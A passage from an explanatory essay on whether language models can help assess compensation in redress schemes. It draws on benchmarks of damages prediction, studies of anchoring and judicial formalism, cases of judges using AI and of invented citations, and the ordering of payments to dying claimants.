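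For each case, a model has to predict the total award in euros. It receives the country, the year, the type of judicial panel, the court's account of the facts, the rights violated and some economic data. It does not receive the amount the applicants claimed, the government's reply, the court's reasoning about compensation or the final order. The court has already established the facts and found a violation, so the model does not have to resolve conflicting accounts.

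The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual amounts. Pu and colleagues also measured the median error, how well each method ranked the cases, and how well it identified cases where nothing was awarded. Their simplest comparison method predicts €3,200 for every case, which is the median award in the training cases.

The most accurate method was CatBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It works from a table of features such as the country, the rights violated and the number of applicants. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to output an amount. The similar-cases method finds twenty earlier cases that resemble the new one and takes their median award. GPT-5.4 and the Qwen3.5 models are general language models, which the researchers only prompted.

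| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| CatBoost | €9,881 |
| ModernBERT, with the table of features | €10,074 |
| Median of twenty similar cases | €10,177 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, step by step | €10,782 |
| €3,200 for every case | €11,006 |
| Nothing for every case | €11,713 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | €16,266 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step with up to five earlier cases | €22,051 |
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | €25,438 |

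The best prompted model, Qwen3.5-9B, is one of the smallest. Its lead over the constant guess is small enough to be due to chance. CatBoost's lead is statistically reliable but only 10 per cent.

GPT-5.4 made many reasonable predictions, but its average error was worse than CatBoost's because its worst mistakes were so large. When it answered directly, its median error was €4,800, though in one case out of twenty it was wrong by €104,000 or more. With step-by-step prompting, it came within 50 per cent of the court's figure in 1,050 cases, over twice as many as CatBoost's 485. A claims office would have to catch the large mistakes before it could benefit from the good predictions.

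CatBoost was better than GPT-5.4 at ordering cases by the size of the award. Its rank correlation with the court's awards was 0.53, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, while GPT-5.4's was 0.27 with step-by-step prompting. A method can also track the relative size of awards but get the amounts wrong. The larger Qwen3.5-Plus, prompted step by step, had the highest linear correlation with the actual awards of any method, also 0.53, but its average error was €19,080. Linear correlation ignores scale, so a method that doubled every award would score a perfect 1.

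Earlier awards improved estimates from simple arithmetic more reliably than estimates from language models. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus did worse when given up to five earlier cases with the court's awards and reasoning. The error of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, fell from €16,748 to €11,674, which is still worse than the constant guess. Replacing the court's account of the facts with a short list of features cut the average input from 1,945 words to 102. This reduced GPT-5.4's step-by-step error to €14,384 but made Qwen3.5-9B slightly less accurate.

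Because of the cost, Pu and colleagues generally ran each prompted model once, so small differences between these models mean little. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and they may do better. But many of the judgments were public before companies trained the tested models, and any judgment a model had already read would inflate its score.

*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, supports the same conclusion with a different measure. Nine models drafted the reasoning and orders for 3,462 real cases. Each payment was scored by dividing the gap between the model's amount and the court's by the larger of the two, then subtracting the result from 1. If the court ordered 10,000 yuan, a model would score 0.8 for either 8,000 or 12,500. This formula prevents a few huge awards from dominating the average.

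The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.76 on payments in civil cases but only 0.44 in administrative cases, where citizens sue public bodies. GPT-5.4 scored 0.75 and 0.43. Gemini was good at predicting whether the court would uphold an administrative claim, scoring 0.85 on a separate scale, also from 0 to 1. Civil payments include debts and other sums that a court can add up, which may explain some of the gap. Administrative payments include refunds as well as compensation, so the lower score doesn't measure only how models value suffering.

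### Ninety applicants and one award

Some of the largest errors in the Strasbourg test seem to have come from multiplying an ordinary award for one person by the number of applicants. In a case with 90 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, and the court awarded €12,500. The prediction is exactly 90 times €5,000, the median non-zero award in the training cases. In another case, with 195 applicants, the model predicted €1,500,000, and the court awarded €7,500.

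Two mistakes of this size add €666 to the average error over all 2,897 cases, which is more than half of CatBoost's €1,125 lead over the constant guess.

The court often awards one lump sum to all the applicants together or pays only some of them, for instance because the others never asked for compensation. The step-by-step prompt included a warning not to multiply by the number of applicants or add up separate amounts for each right. GPT-5.4's error fell by 36 per cent with that prompt, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reasoning in steps and how much from being given this fact about the court. Qwen3.5-Plus became less accurate with the same prompt.

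In a redress scheme, multiplying an amount per person by the number of victims would usually be right. If 90 former residents of a children's home had suffered similar abuse, €450,000 would give each of them €5,000, while the court's €12,500, shared equally, would give each €139. The model was wrong about how this court makes awards, and the benchmark cannot show whether the model would value one resident's suffering sensibly.

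### Nil awards and very large ones

The court awarded nothing for suffering in 953 of the test cases, about a third, and these were not only the mildest violations. In 58 per cent of the nil awards across the whole benchmark, the court held that its finding of a violation was sufficient satisfaction. In another 36 per cent, the applicant had not claimed any money for suffering. In most of the rest, the applicant had failed to support the claim or had broken the court's rules for submitting it.

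A model given only the facts of a case has little chance of predicting a nil award. Someone whom the police tortured may receive nothing because a lawyer missed a deadline, and the facts of the torture would be the same if the lawyer had met it. GPT-5.4 almost never predicted nil. The constant guess is wrong by €3,200 in every nil case. CatBoost's average error in these cases was only slightly lower, at €3,089, and Qwen3.5-9B's was €6,597.

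Very large awards were hard to predict for different reasons. They are rare in the training data, and CatBoost learned from the logarithms of the awards, which penalises underestimating a huge award less than training on euros would. Only 118 test cases, or 4 per cent, had awards above €50,000, but they account for 52 per cent of CatBoost's total error, with an average error of about €126,000. Qwen3.5-9B did somewhat better on these cases, but its average error of about €113,000 was still too large for its estimates to be usable.

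Pu and colleagues then gave two models the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning about compensation, but still hid the award. Both models worked as agents that could look up legal guidance and earlier cases before answering. Qwen3.5-Plus's average error fell from €18,220 to €8,810, and MiniMax-M2.7's fell from €16,571 to €8,819. Both now recognised nearly all the cases in which the court awarded nothing.

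Most of this gain came from recognising nil awards. Before MiniMax-M2.7 saw the reasoning, its errors on nil cases contributed €7,230 to its average error. Removing those errors alone would have cut the average to €9,341, most of the way to the €8,819 it reached with the reasoning. In the cases where the court awarded money, the average error fell by only about 6 per cent, from roughly €13,900 to €13,100. A rule that assigned zero to every nil case and €5,000 to all the others would have had an average error of €9,528.

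The models could therefore read a statement that no money was due and act on it, which would be useful for checking files. But they were not much better at finding the right amount, even when given the claim and the court's reasoning.

### Whether a lower error would mean fairer awards

Awarding nothing in every case would be an indefensible redress policy, but it has a lower average error than GPT-5.4 achieved with any prompt in the test. A third of the awards are nil and most of the others are small, so a low guess is usually close.

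A perfect score would only mean that a model had reproduced the court's awards. Because the court considers local economic conditions, it may award different amounts for similar injuries in different countries. A model that learned this pattern would predict awards accurately, but a national scheme that paid people in poor towns less for the same beating would violate proportionality. Pu and colleagues also warn that past awards reflect which victims and kinds of suffering the court has recognised. They recommend against using the models to inform court decisions or advise applicants.

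Pu and colleagues' benchmark counts any difference from the actual award as an error. They accept that several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts, and suggest that future tests also use acceptable ranges.

The measure also treats paying too much and paying too little as equally bad, which the Post Office standard does not. Suppose an assessor thinks the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from £20,000 to £40,000, and that underpaying by a pound is *k* times as bad as overpaying by a pound. Raising the offer by a pound improves it as long as *k* times the chance that the offer is too low exceeds the chance that it is already high enough. The best offer therefore has a *k* / (*k* + 1) chance of being high enough. That offer is £30,000 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and £35,000 if underpaying is three times as bad. The Inquiry's "top end" would be £40,000, which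 makes sense if overpayment hardly matters or if the state owes generosity as part of the redress.

A model that always offered such claimants £35,000 might follow the government's standard better than one that offered £30,000, but have a larger average error.

### How the sum claimed can pull an award

Seeing a number can shift a person's own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a damages claim, the obvious anchor is the sum the claimant asks for. *Anchoring bias in jury trials*, an article by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, summarises a 1996 experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which mock jurors awarded more when the plaintiff demanded more, other things being equal. It also cites research by Diamond and colleagues (2011) on 31 real civil cases. The demands influenced those juries too, although jurors were more critical of demands for pain and suffering than of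 demands for financial losses.

According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Englich and colleagues found in 2006 that even experienced legal professionals moved the sentences they gave towards irrelevant numbers, including one they had rolled themselves on dice.

Results on anchoring in language models are mixed. Among the studies reviewed in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Huang and colleagues found that larger models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less susceptible. Takenami and colleagues found the same for reasoning models in price negotiations. But Lou and Sun reported that stronger GPT models still followed the anchor, even when told to ignore it or to think step by step.

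A model's confidence may explain some of the disagreement. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) discusses work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence followed it even when their own answers were accurate. If the same holds for redress, models would probably be prone to anchoring, because they have little reason to be confident about how much compensation fourteen months of beatings warrants.

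An earlier assessor's figure could have the same effect as a claimant's. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models graded writing and other work, and seven gave lower scores when they could see an earlier evaluation, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, a warning reduced the estimated effect on accuracy to zero, give or take about five percentage points. An office that asked a model to review an official's offer might get back a similar figure and mistake it for independent support.

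These experiments mostly concern grades, prices and general estimates, so they offer only indirect evidence about damages. The Strasbourg test is more relevant, but it cannot isolate anchoring, because the two agents received the claims and the court's reasoning together and nobody varied the sum claimed. Moving towards the sum claimed is not always a mistake, because in Strasbourg that sum can in practice cap the award, and a claim for lost earnings may contain information about the loss.

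A larger demand for pain and humiliation may show only that the claimant had a better lawyer. The woman from the children's home may have no idea what to ask for. If she names £5,000 because it seems polite, a model that follows her figure would award her less than another resident with the same history who asked for more. A scheme can avoid some of this by not asking claimants to value their own suffering. If it does ask, it can have the model propose an amount before and after the model is given her figure, and require an official to explain any change.

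## Applying the rules and knowing when to depart from them

Suppose the scheme's rules say that claims must arrive by 31 December, and the woman's form arrives on 9 January because she spent December in hospital. If officials refuse every late claim, they treat her the same as everyone else who was late. Claimants have good reason to want this consistency, given the complaints that the Windrush scheme paid siblings different amounts on the same facts. But refusing her would be harsh and would do nothing to repair the wrong.

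Redress rules often allow departures from the usual award. Ireland's scheme for children's institutions let assessors exceed its normal maximum in exceptional cases, and the Post Office standard can require more than a court would award. An official who strictly applied the ordinary law of damages to a postmaster's claim would therefore be breaking the scheme's rules.

Lawyers call an instruction a rule if it settles the answer once the facts are clear, as a deadline does. A standard, such as "accept late claims where there is good reason", leaves some discretion to whoever applies it. Formalism means deciding by the stated rule alone, without weighing sympathy or consequences. Legal realists hold that judges often depart from the stated rule for moral or practical reasons, and many realists think the law works better as a result.

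Equal treatment and discretion conflict less than they seem to. Excusing the woman's delay treats like cases alike if the office would excuse anyone who was in hospital at the deadline. An official who excuses her because she was pleasant on the phone, but refuses a rude man from the same ward, is not treating like cases alike. A model that helps with such decisions therefore has to identify what makes a claim unusual, assess whether the purpose of the rule still applies, and ignore how likeable the claimant is.

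### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a case that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal issue was whether prosecutors must show that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

The experimenters varied the precedent and the description of the defendant. Some judges received an earlier appeal decision that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, while others received one that did, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had helped lead a reconciliation commission or an unrepentant one who had ridiculed the tribunal. The experimenters treated this difference as legally irrelevant, though Posner and Saran concede that a judge could take remorse as a clue to what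 the defendant had intended.

GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 times for each of its four versions. The model could not process all the case documents at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier appeal decision.

The judges and GPT-4o differed most clearly when the earlier decision supported the conviction. In those cases, the judges upheld every conviction of the unrepentant man but only 40 per cent of those of the remorseful one, while GPT-4o upheld 96 and 100 per cent respectively. Over the whole experiment, the earlier decision significantly affected only GPT-4o's rulings, and sympathy significantly affected only the judges'. The human figures are rough because only about eight judges ruled on each version. The judges upheld the remorseful man's conviction more often when the earlier decision favoured reversing it, which looks like noise.

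Neither the judges nor GPT-4o mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. So a redress claimant who receives a letter citing only the rules can't be sure that only the rules decided the claim. Three of the judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their ruling, which GPT-4o never did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It often mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation, but dismissed it as not making up for the crimes. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its rulings, which also no longer followed the earlier decision.

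In another attempt, Posner and Saran had GPT-4o read a classic article in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a case. It plausibly predicted that the five would also disagree about the war crimes appeal. But when they told it to adopt each philosophy in turn, it upheld the remorseful man's conviction every time. As a realist, it gave moral and practical arguments for the existing law.

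An office that writes "use discretion where the strict rule would be unfair" into a model's instructions may therefore change the wording of its decision letters without changing the decisions. However, Posner and Saran report these attempts only for GPT-4o, which is an old model. They repeated the basic experiment 14 times with other models and settings. Sympathy helped the defendant in three repeats, counted against him in one and made no significant difference in ten, including both runs of Gemini 3 Pro.

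Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case to 91 law students, who followed the earlier decision and ignored sympathy, much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, since hardly anyone would prefer students as judges. The inference seems weak, because experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or questioning a witness but worse at ignoring whether they like someone. The experiment also doesn't show that the judges' leniency towards the remorseful man was wise.

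### A car accident and a cap on damages

A second experiment is closer to redress because the ruling determines how much money an injured person receives. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 US federal judges. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court had already valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The only decision left was which state's law to apply.

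The expected answer depends on where the court sits. A court in Wyoming follows a rule that it must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota follows a standard. It must decide which state has "the most significant relationship" to the accident and the people involved, and apply that state's law. Based on earlier decisions, Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other, so the two courts should always reach opposite results.

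| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Expected law | Damages | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

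Klerman and Spamann also varied which of the two people deserved more sympathy, for instance by contrasting a paramedic with a drug dealer. GPT-5 decided each of the eight resulting versions 25 times.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases (52 per cent). Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges followed Wyoming's rule in 10 of 13 cases (77 per cent) and South Dakota's standard in 22 of 48 (46 per cent).

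The comparison is not quite even. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran acknowledge that running one model 200 times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 200 judges. They also checked whether GPT-5 might have got the answers from the published study, and it could not identify the source of the materials.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 and GPT-4o scored 90, but GPT-4.1 scored only 50 because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, whichever court was hearing the case. It was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one, so an office that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have seen a perfect score.

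### When a departure is not a mistake

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges were wrong 48 per cent of the time. South Dakota's standard lists several things to weigh, including where the injury happened and where the two people's relationship was centred, and it treats a shared home state only as "likely" to decide the matter. One judge pointed out that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and called the shared home in Nebraska "trivial" by comparison. They doubt that anyone can call that judge's reasoning an error. If every answer under the South Dakota standard were acceptable, only 3 of the 61 judges would have been wrong.

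The judges' written reasons suggest that this is too generous. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 reasoned that the two people lived in different states. That was true only because the driver had moved after the accident, and the test depends on where they lived when it happened. These judges seem to have misapplied the standard rather than used their discretion under it.

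The departures also tended to favour the injured woman. When South Dakota's standard pointed to the Kansas cap, 17 of 23 judges did not apply it. When the standard pointed to full damages, only 9 of 25 applied the cap. Over the whole experiment, judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law they were expected to follow required it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges found it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of what the court had found she was owed. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment. The pattern is not statistically significant, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

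GPT-4o showed the same tendency. All 21 of its departures were in the South Dakota cases that called for the cap, so each gave the woman the full $750,000. In seven of them, it mentioned that Nebraska has no cap. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never avoided the cap. Posner and Saran conclude that models are moving towards strict formalism, but leave open whether this makes them better or worse than human judges.

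How strictly a decision-maker should apply the rules of a redress scheme depends on what the scheme has promised. If it pays a fixed sum for each month in an institution, the decision-maker should be strict, and an official who quietly adds to awards out of pity is cheating the next claimant. But if it promises generosity where the ordinary law falls short, a strict decision-maker consistently gives claimants less than they are owed.

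Neither experiment can show whether a model would make a justified exception, because neither contains a case where nearly everyone would agree that the rule should be set aside. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can find and apply the governing law amid competing arguments. Researchers would have to give it a claim like the woman's, with the hospital stay on page 40 of the file, to learn whether it would excuse her late form.

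### Claimants who are hard to like

Many people who grew up in abusive institutions have lives that attract little sympathy. A man may have lived in the same children's home as the woman, suffered the same beatings and later gone to prison for robbery. If the scheme's rules make convictions irrelevant, he should receive the same as she does.

A formalist model might treat the robber better than a human official would. The closest evidence is the car accident case involving a drug dealer, in which GPT-5's ruling did not change with the parties' characters. But the court had already valued the injuries, so GPT-5 only had to choose which of two states' laws to apply. Someone assessing the robber's claim would have to decide whether to believe him and how serious his suffering was, and dislike of him could affect either judgement.

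*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a small study, offers some evidence about how models judge character. It tested five models for the virtuous-victim effect, a tendency to think people more moral because someone has harmed them. The models rated the morality of a student whose classmate borrows her iPad and either returns it or breaks it. In an earlier study with human subjects, this kind of harm raised the victim's moral rating by 0.5 points on a nine-point scale. The models' ratings rose by 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) to 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) when the classmate broke the iPad.

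People tend to give less of this credit to victims who do not fit their idea of innocence. In the human comparison, participants rated a woman who first agreed to sexual intimacy and then withdrew her consent before the assault 0.9 points lower than one who never agreed. Liu found no such penalty in the models, but only two of the five, both versions of ChatGPT, rated both women. They gave each woman the maximum of 9, which could easily hide a difference.

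Liu also tested the halo effect, in which prestige in one respect colours other judgements:

| What Liu varied | Human comparison | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or prestigious company sued for discrimination | Prestigious company pays 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| Receptionist or doctor who stole from patients | Doctor's sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
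| Expert witness from Ohio State or Yale | Death sentence rated 1.5 points likelier (out of 10) with the Ohio State expert | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The first result matters most for redress because if a model awards more when the defendant is famous, a former resident of a home run by a well-known church could receive more than someone who suffered the same abuse in a little-known one. On average, the models were less biased than the human benchmarks on all three halo tests, but Liu collected only about ten answers per prompt and took the human figures from earlier studies that used different stories. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers on two of the three tests.

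None of the victims in Liu's study had a criminal record, so it gives no direct evidence about the robber. It does suggest one way he could be disadvantaged even if his convictions don't count against him. If a model rates victims more favorably when they seem blameless, and he doesn't get that benefit, his account may look weaker than the woman's.

He faces a different risk if the scheme's rules reduce awards to people with serious convictions but allow exceptions. A formalist model would apply the reduction reliably, but it might overlook the argument that the beatings helped lead him to prison, or mention it only to dismiss it, as GPT-4o did with the remorseful defendant. A scheme could reduce both risks by hiding convictions from the model when the rules make them irrelevant, and having an official decide every case in which an exception is possible.

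### Judges and arbitrators who have used AI

Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, disclosed that he had used AI to produce his decision in the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes it as apparently the first published British decision of its kind. The eleven appeals, worth about £15 million in total, depended partly on old correspondence, and the taxpayers wanted HMRC, the tax authority, to hand over more documents.

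McNall used a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat provided for judges, mainly to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He thought the case suited this approach because both sides had put their whole argument in writing and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. Many redress claims would require a decision about honesty.

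The decision also shows a judge departing from a rule and explaining why. Parties in that tribunal normally disclose only the documents they intend to rely on. McNall doubted that HMRC had searched properly, partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from its list. He therefore ordered HMRC to search again and to disclose documents that harmed its case. He acknowledged that this was unusual and said that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself. Both sides could see which rule he had set aside and what evidence had led him to do it, so either could challenge the step on appeal.

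In Colombia, an appeal judge went further, asking ChatGPT 3.5 legal questions about the health rights of autistic children and copying the questions and answers into the reasons for the ruling. The mother of an autistic child wanted the health insurer to waive fees and pay for transport to his therapy. Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether the judge's use of ChatGPT had violated the right to due process. Its judgment, the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), lets judges use such tools as long as they do not hand over the task of judging. The court also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers the judiciary, to publicise the judgment. The council's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) went to judicial staff across the country that September.

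A later Colombian case had more serious consequences. According to El Cronista, a criminal court uploaded a signed draft judgment that already contained conclusions about the defendant's guilt. The court called the upload a mistake and said the draft was not its final decision. The Supreme Court found passages in which generative AI had evidently structured the analysis of the evidence. It transferred the case to another judge because the draft's existence raised reasonable doubts about the first court's neutrality. It did not annul the steps already taken in the trial.

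In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private disputes, announced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The tool first summarises each party's submissions, and the parties say whether the summaries are accurate. It then drafts an award using past decisions and a standard rulebook. According to AAA, a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, revises the draft where necessary and signs it.

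Letting the parties correct the summary is a good idea for redress schemes too. The woman from the children's home is more likely than any official to notice that a summary leaves out half of what happened to her. There is little evidence yet of how well the tool works. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent, which at that point could only have been a projection.

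### Invented authorities

Language models sometimes cite legal decisions that do not exist. Invented citations led a Quebec court to annul an arbitrator's award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

The dispute was about the deadline for bringing a claim. The law firm Gleiss Lutz puts the claim at about CAD 1.2 million, for services provided to a public health institution between 2019 and 2022. According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, the contract allowed 90 days, while Quebec's civil code allows three years. The arbitrator held that the shorter limit was valid and dismissed the claim as too late.

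According to the extracts from the court's judgment in Sookman (2026), the only legal authorities the arbitrator used to support his own reasoning were a legal article that nobody could find and four earlier decisions that did not exist. The reference numbers of the three supposed court judgments belonged to unrelated cases. A real decision with a reference similar to the fourth did involve a 30-day limit, but a statute had set that limit, not a contract.

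The health institution argued that the court needed expert evidence to find that the arbitrator had used AI. The court applied the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, and held that the invented authorities throughout his reasoning were enough to meet it. It concluded that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. It gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who will have to consider the deadline afresh.

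The court did not forbid the use of AI, and it accepted that an award with a few false references on a minor point might survive. But as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains, it held decision-makers to a stricter duty than lawyers, because a decision's legitimacy comes from the reasons the decision-maker personally gives. This would be a sensible principle for redress schemes. The claimant in Quebec could go to court and prove that the cases were false, but a survivor without a lawyer, whose refusal letter cites a decision about late claims, will probably assume that the decision exists.

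The Quebec court also warned that computer programs follow set logic to a predetermined result and are therefore too rigid for discretionary decisions. That describes a tariff calculator better than a language model, whose answers to the same legal question can vary. The problem in this case was fabrication, not rigidity. The arbitrator needed to know what the courts had said about short contractual deadlines, but the account in his award was made up.

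Invented cases more often come from the people appearing before a tribunal. In one British tax case, HMRC could not find the decisions a taxpayer had cited about a support scheme for the self-employed. He withdrew them and later accepted that he had used AI to help prepare his argument. The judge then issued guidance on using AI, according to ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI*. City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that a former restaurateur cited fabricated cases in a dispute with HMRC over about £51,000. He lost the appeal but avoided contempt proceedings.

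Redress schemes should expect the same from claimants. Few survivors can afford a lawyer, and a chatbot that helps them set out a claim costs little or nothing. A scheme that rejected every claim containing a false citation would treat everyone alike, but it would mostly punish people who had no way of checking. The First-tier Tribunal was more lenient in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026). HMRC asked it to throw out the appeal of a man who was representing himself, in a case that involved both a lack of cooperation with the tribunal and inaccurate use of AI. The judge refused and let the appeal continue.

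## Deciding who is paid first when claimants are dying

Even if a redress scheme accepts the woman's account, sets a fair amount and excuses her late form, she may die before the money arrives. She is seventy, and many people who claim for old wrongs are older or seriously ill. An office that cannot deal with every claim at once has to choose an order, which affects which claimants live long enough to be paid.

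### What a claimant loses by waiting

The Infected Blood Inquiry's *Additional Report on Compensation* (July 2025) quotes a claimant who felt "as if we are waiting to die, in limbo". The inquiry had already criticised the British government for delaying its decisions on compensation. It argued that ministers knew people deserved redress and that withholding it prolonged the injustice.

In August 2022, three former health secretaries urged the prime minister to make interim payments. They said that more than 400 people had died since the inquiry started, and cited an estimate that an infected person was dying every four days. At that rate, about 40 more would die before being paid if the government waited until the end of the year. The government agreed to the payments two weeks later.

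If someone with an eligible claim dies, the Infected Blood Compensation Authority (IBCA) pays their estate, whether they died before or after accepting an offer, as it explains in *If someone dies while making a claim*. This rule is important because heirs have often shared the hardship. Without it, the state would also save money by handling claims slowly, since more claimants would die waiting.

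Someone who has died cannot spend the money on care or read the letter in which the state accepts what it did. Death also slows the claim. According to IBCA's *Compensation for someone who was infected and has died*, IBCA cannot start an estate's claim until someone has probate, the legal right to deal with a dead person's property. Families sometimes dispute who should have probate.

The scheme also compensates "affected" people, meaning the partners, parents, children, siblings and unpaid carers of someone infected. An affected person's estate can claim only if that person died between 21 May 2024 and 31 March 2031, according to IBCA's *Registration now open for deceased affected compensation claims*. If an infected person's mother died on 20 May 2024, the day the inquiry published its main report, her estate cannot claim. The regulations that changed the rule on affected estates took effect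 on 31 December 2025 (IBCA's *Third infected blood compensation scheme regulations come into law*, 2025). The window is wider than the inquiry had recommended, according to the debate in Westminster Brief's *Infected blood compensation scheme*.

### Ways to pay people sooner

The simplest tool is a priority rule. The infected blood scheme follows the inquiry's criteria, which give priority to people at the end of life, people with advanced liver disease and people aged 75 or over. IBCA's *Community update* (2026) describes how the authority applies these criteria within each group of claimants. By July 2026, it had invited every registered person in the "never compensated" group who was nearing the end of life, and was moving on to those with advanced liver disease. For the estate of someone who has died, priority depends on the health and age of the person who will inherit.

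The Home Office made a similar change to the Windrush scheme in January 2026, giving priority to claimants aged 75 and over, as it already did to people with critical or life-shortening illnesses. The ministerial statement, reproduced in EIN's *Home Office announces significant changes to the Windrush compensation scheme*, refers to community concerns about people dying before they received compensation. Clive Foster, the Windrush Commissioner, welcomed the change, but it came late. The Home Office had already concluded over 94 per cent of cases, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Greater, faster compensation for Windrush victims* (2026).

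An age limit is easy to apply but only a rough guide to who will die soon. A healthy woman of 76 qualifies, but a man of 68 with early heart disease qualifies only if he can use the illness route. This is a particular problem for survivors of abusive institutions, who have high rates of illness.

Schemes can also make interim payments. Under the January reforms, a Windrush claimant who asks for a review of a final decision can receive up to 75 per cent of the compensation in advance. If the Home Office calculates the advance from the award under review, someone challenging a nil award will get nothing in advance.

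From October 2024, the government offered £100,000 to the estate of each infected person who had already died, and in July 2025 it announced a further £210,000. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the minister linked the second payment to calls for faster compensation. Only estates of people who had registered with an older support scheme by 17 April 2024 could apply, so the money went to families whose claims already had some official record. Applications closed on 30 October 2026, according to the government's page on the *Infected Blood Interim Compensation Payment Scheme*.

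Fixed sums save time because claimants have less to prove. Nick Thomas-Symonds, the minister responsible for the infected blood scheme, told MPs in April 2026 that a tariff was meant to deliver "broad justice" and avoid searches for individual evidence that would no longer be possible after so long. In the same exchange, reproduced by Westminster Brief, he announced a £60,000 lump sum for infected people who had clear potential to earn more than average but could not prove their earnings. They would need to show that they had been offered, or had recently started, a job with a salary above the median.

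Mike Wood, speaking for the opposition, asked how officials would define "clear potential" without going back to lengthy individual assessments. The payment also treats quite different losses alike. A surgeon whose career ended at thirty and a clerk who had just been offered a slightly better job could both receive £60,000. Whether that loss of proportionality is acceptable depends partly on how long the surgeon would have left to pursue a larger award.

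The authority also plans to pay the core award first where possible, so that people do not have to wait for decisions on supplementary claims.

### How much the order matters

To see the effect of a priority rule, suppose that 1,000 people have valid claims and an office pays 50 of them at the end of each month, finishing in month 20. One hundred claimants are seriously ill, and each has a 5 per cent chance of dying in any month. The other 900 each have a 0.2 per cent chance. When a claimant dies, the claim keeps its place in the queue and the office pays the estate.

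If a person's monthly risk of death is *r* and their turn comes in month *k*, the chance that they die before being paid is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. For a seriously ill claimant, this is 5 per cent in month 1 and 64 per cent in month 20. In a random order, a claimant's turn is equally likely to come in any of the 20 months, so on average 39.1 per cent of the seriously ill and 2.1 per cent of the others would die unpaid.

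The table also shows what happens if the office doubles its speed to 100 payments a month. The numbers are expected deaths before payment, and some do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Order and speed | Seriously ill | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50 a month | 39 | 19 | 58 |
| Seriously ill first, 50 a month | 7 | 20 | 28 |
| Random, 100 a month | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Seriously ill first, 100 a month | 5 | 11 | 16 |

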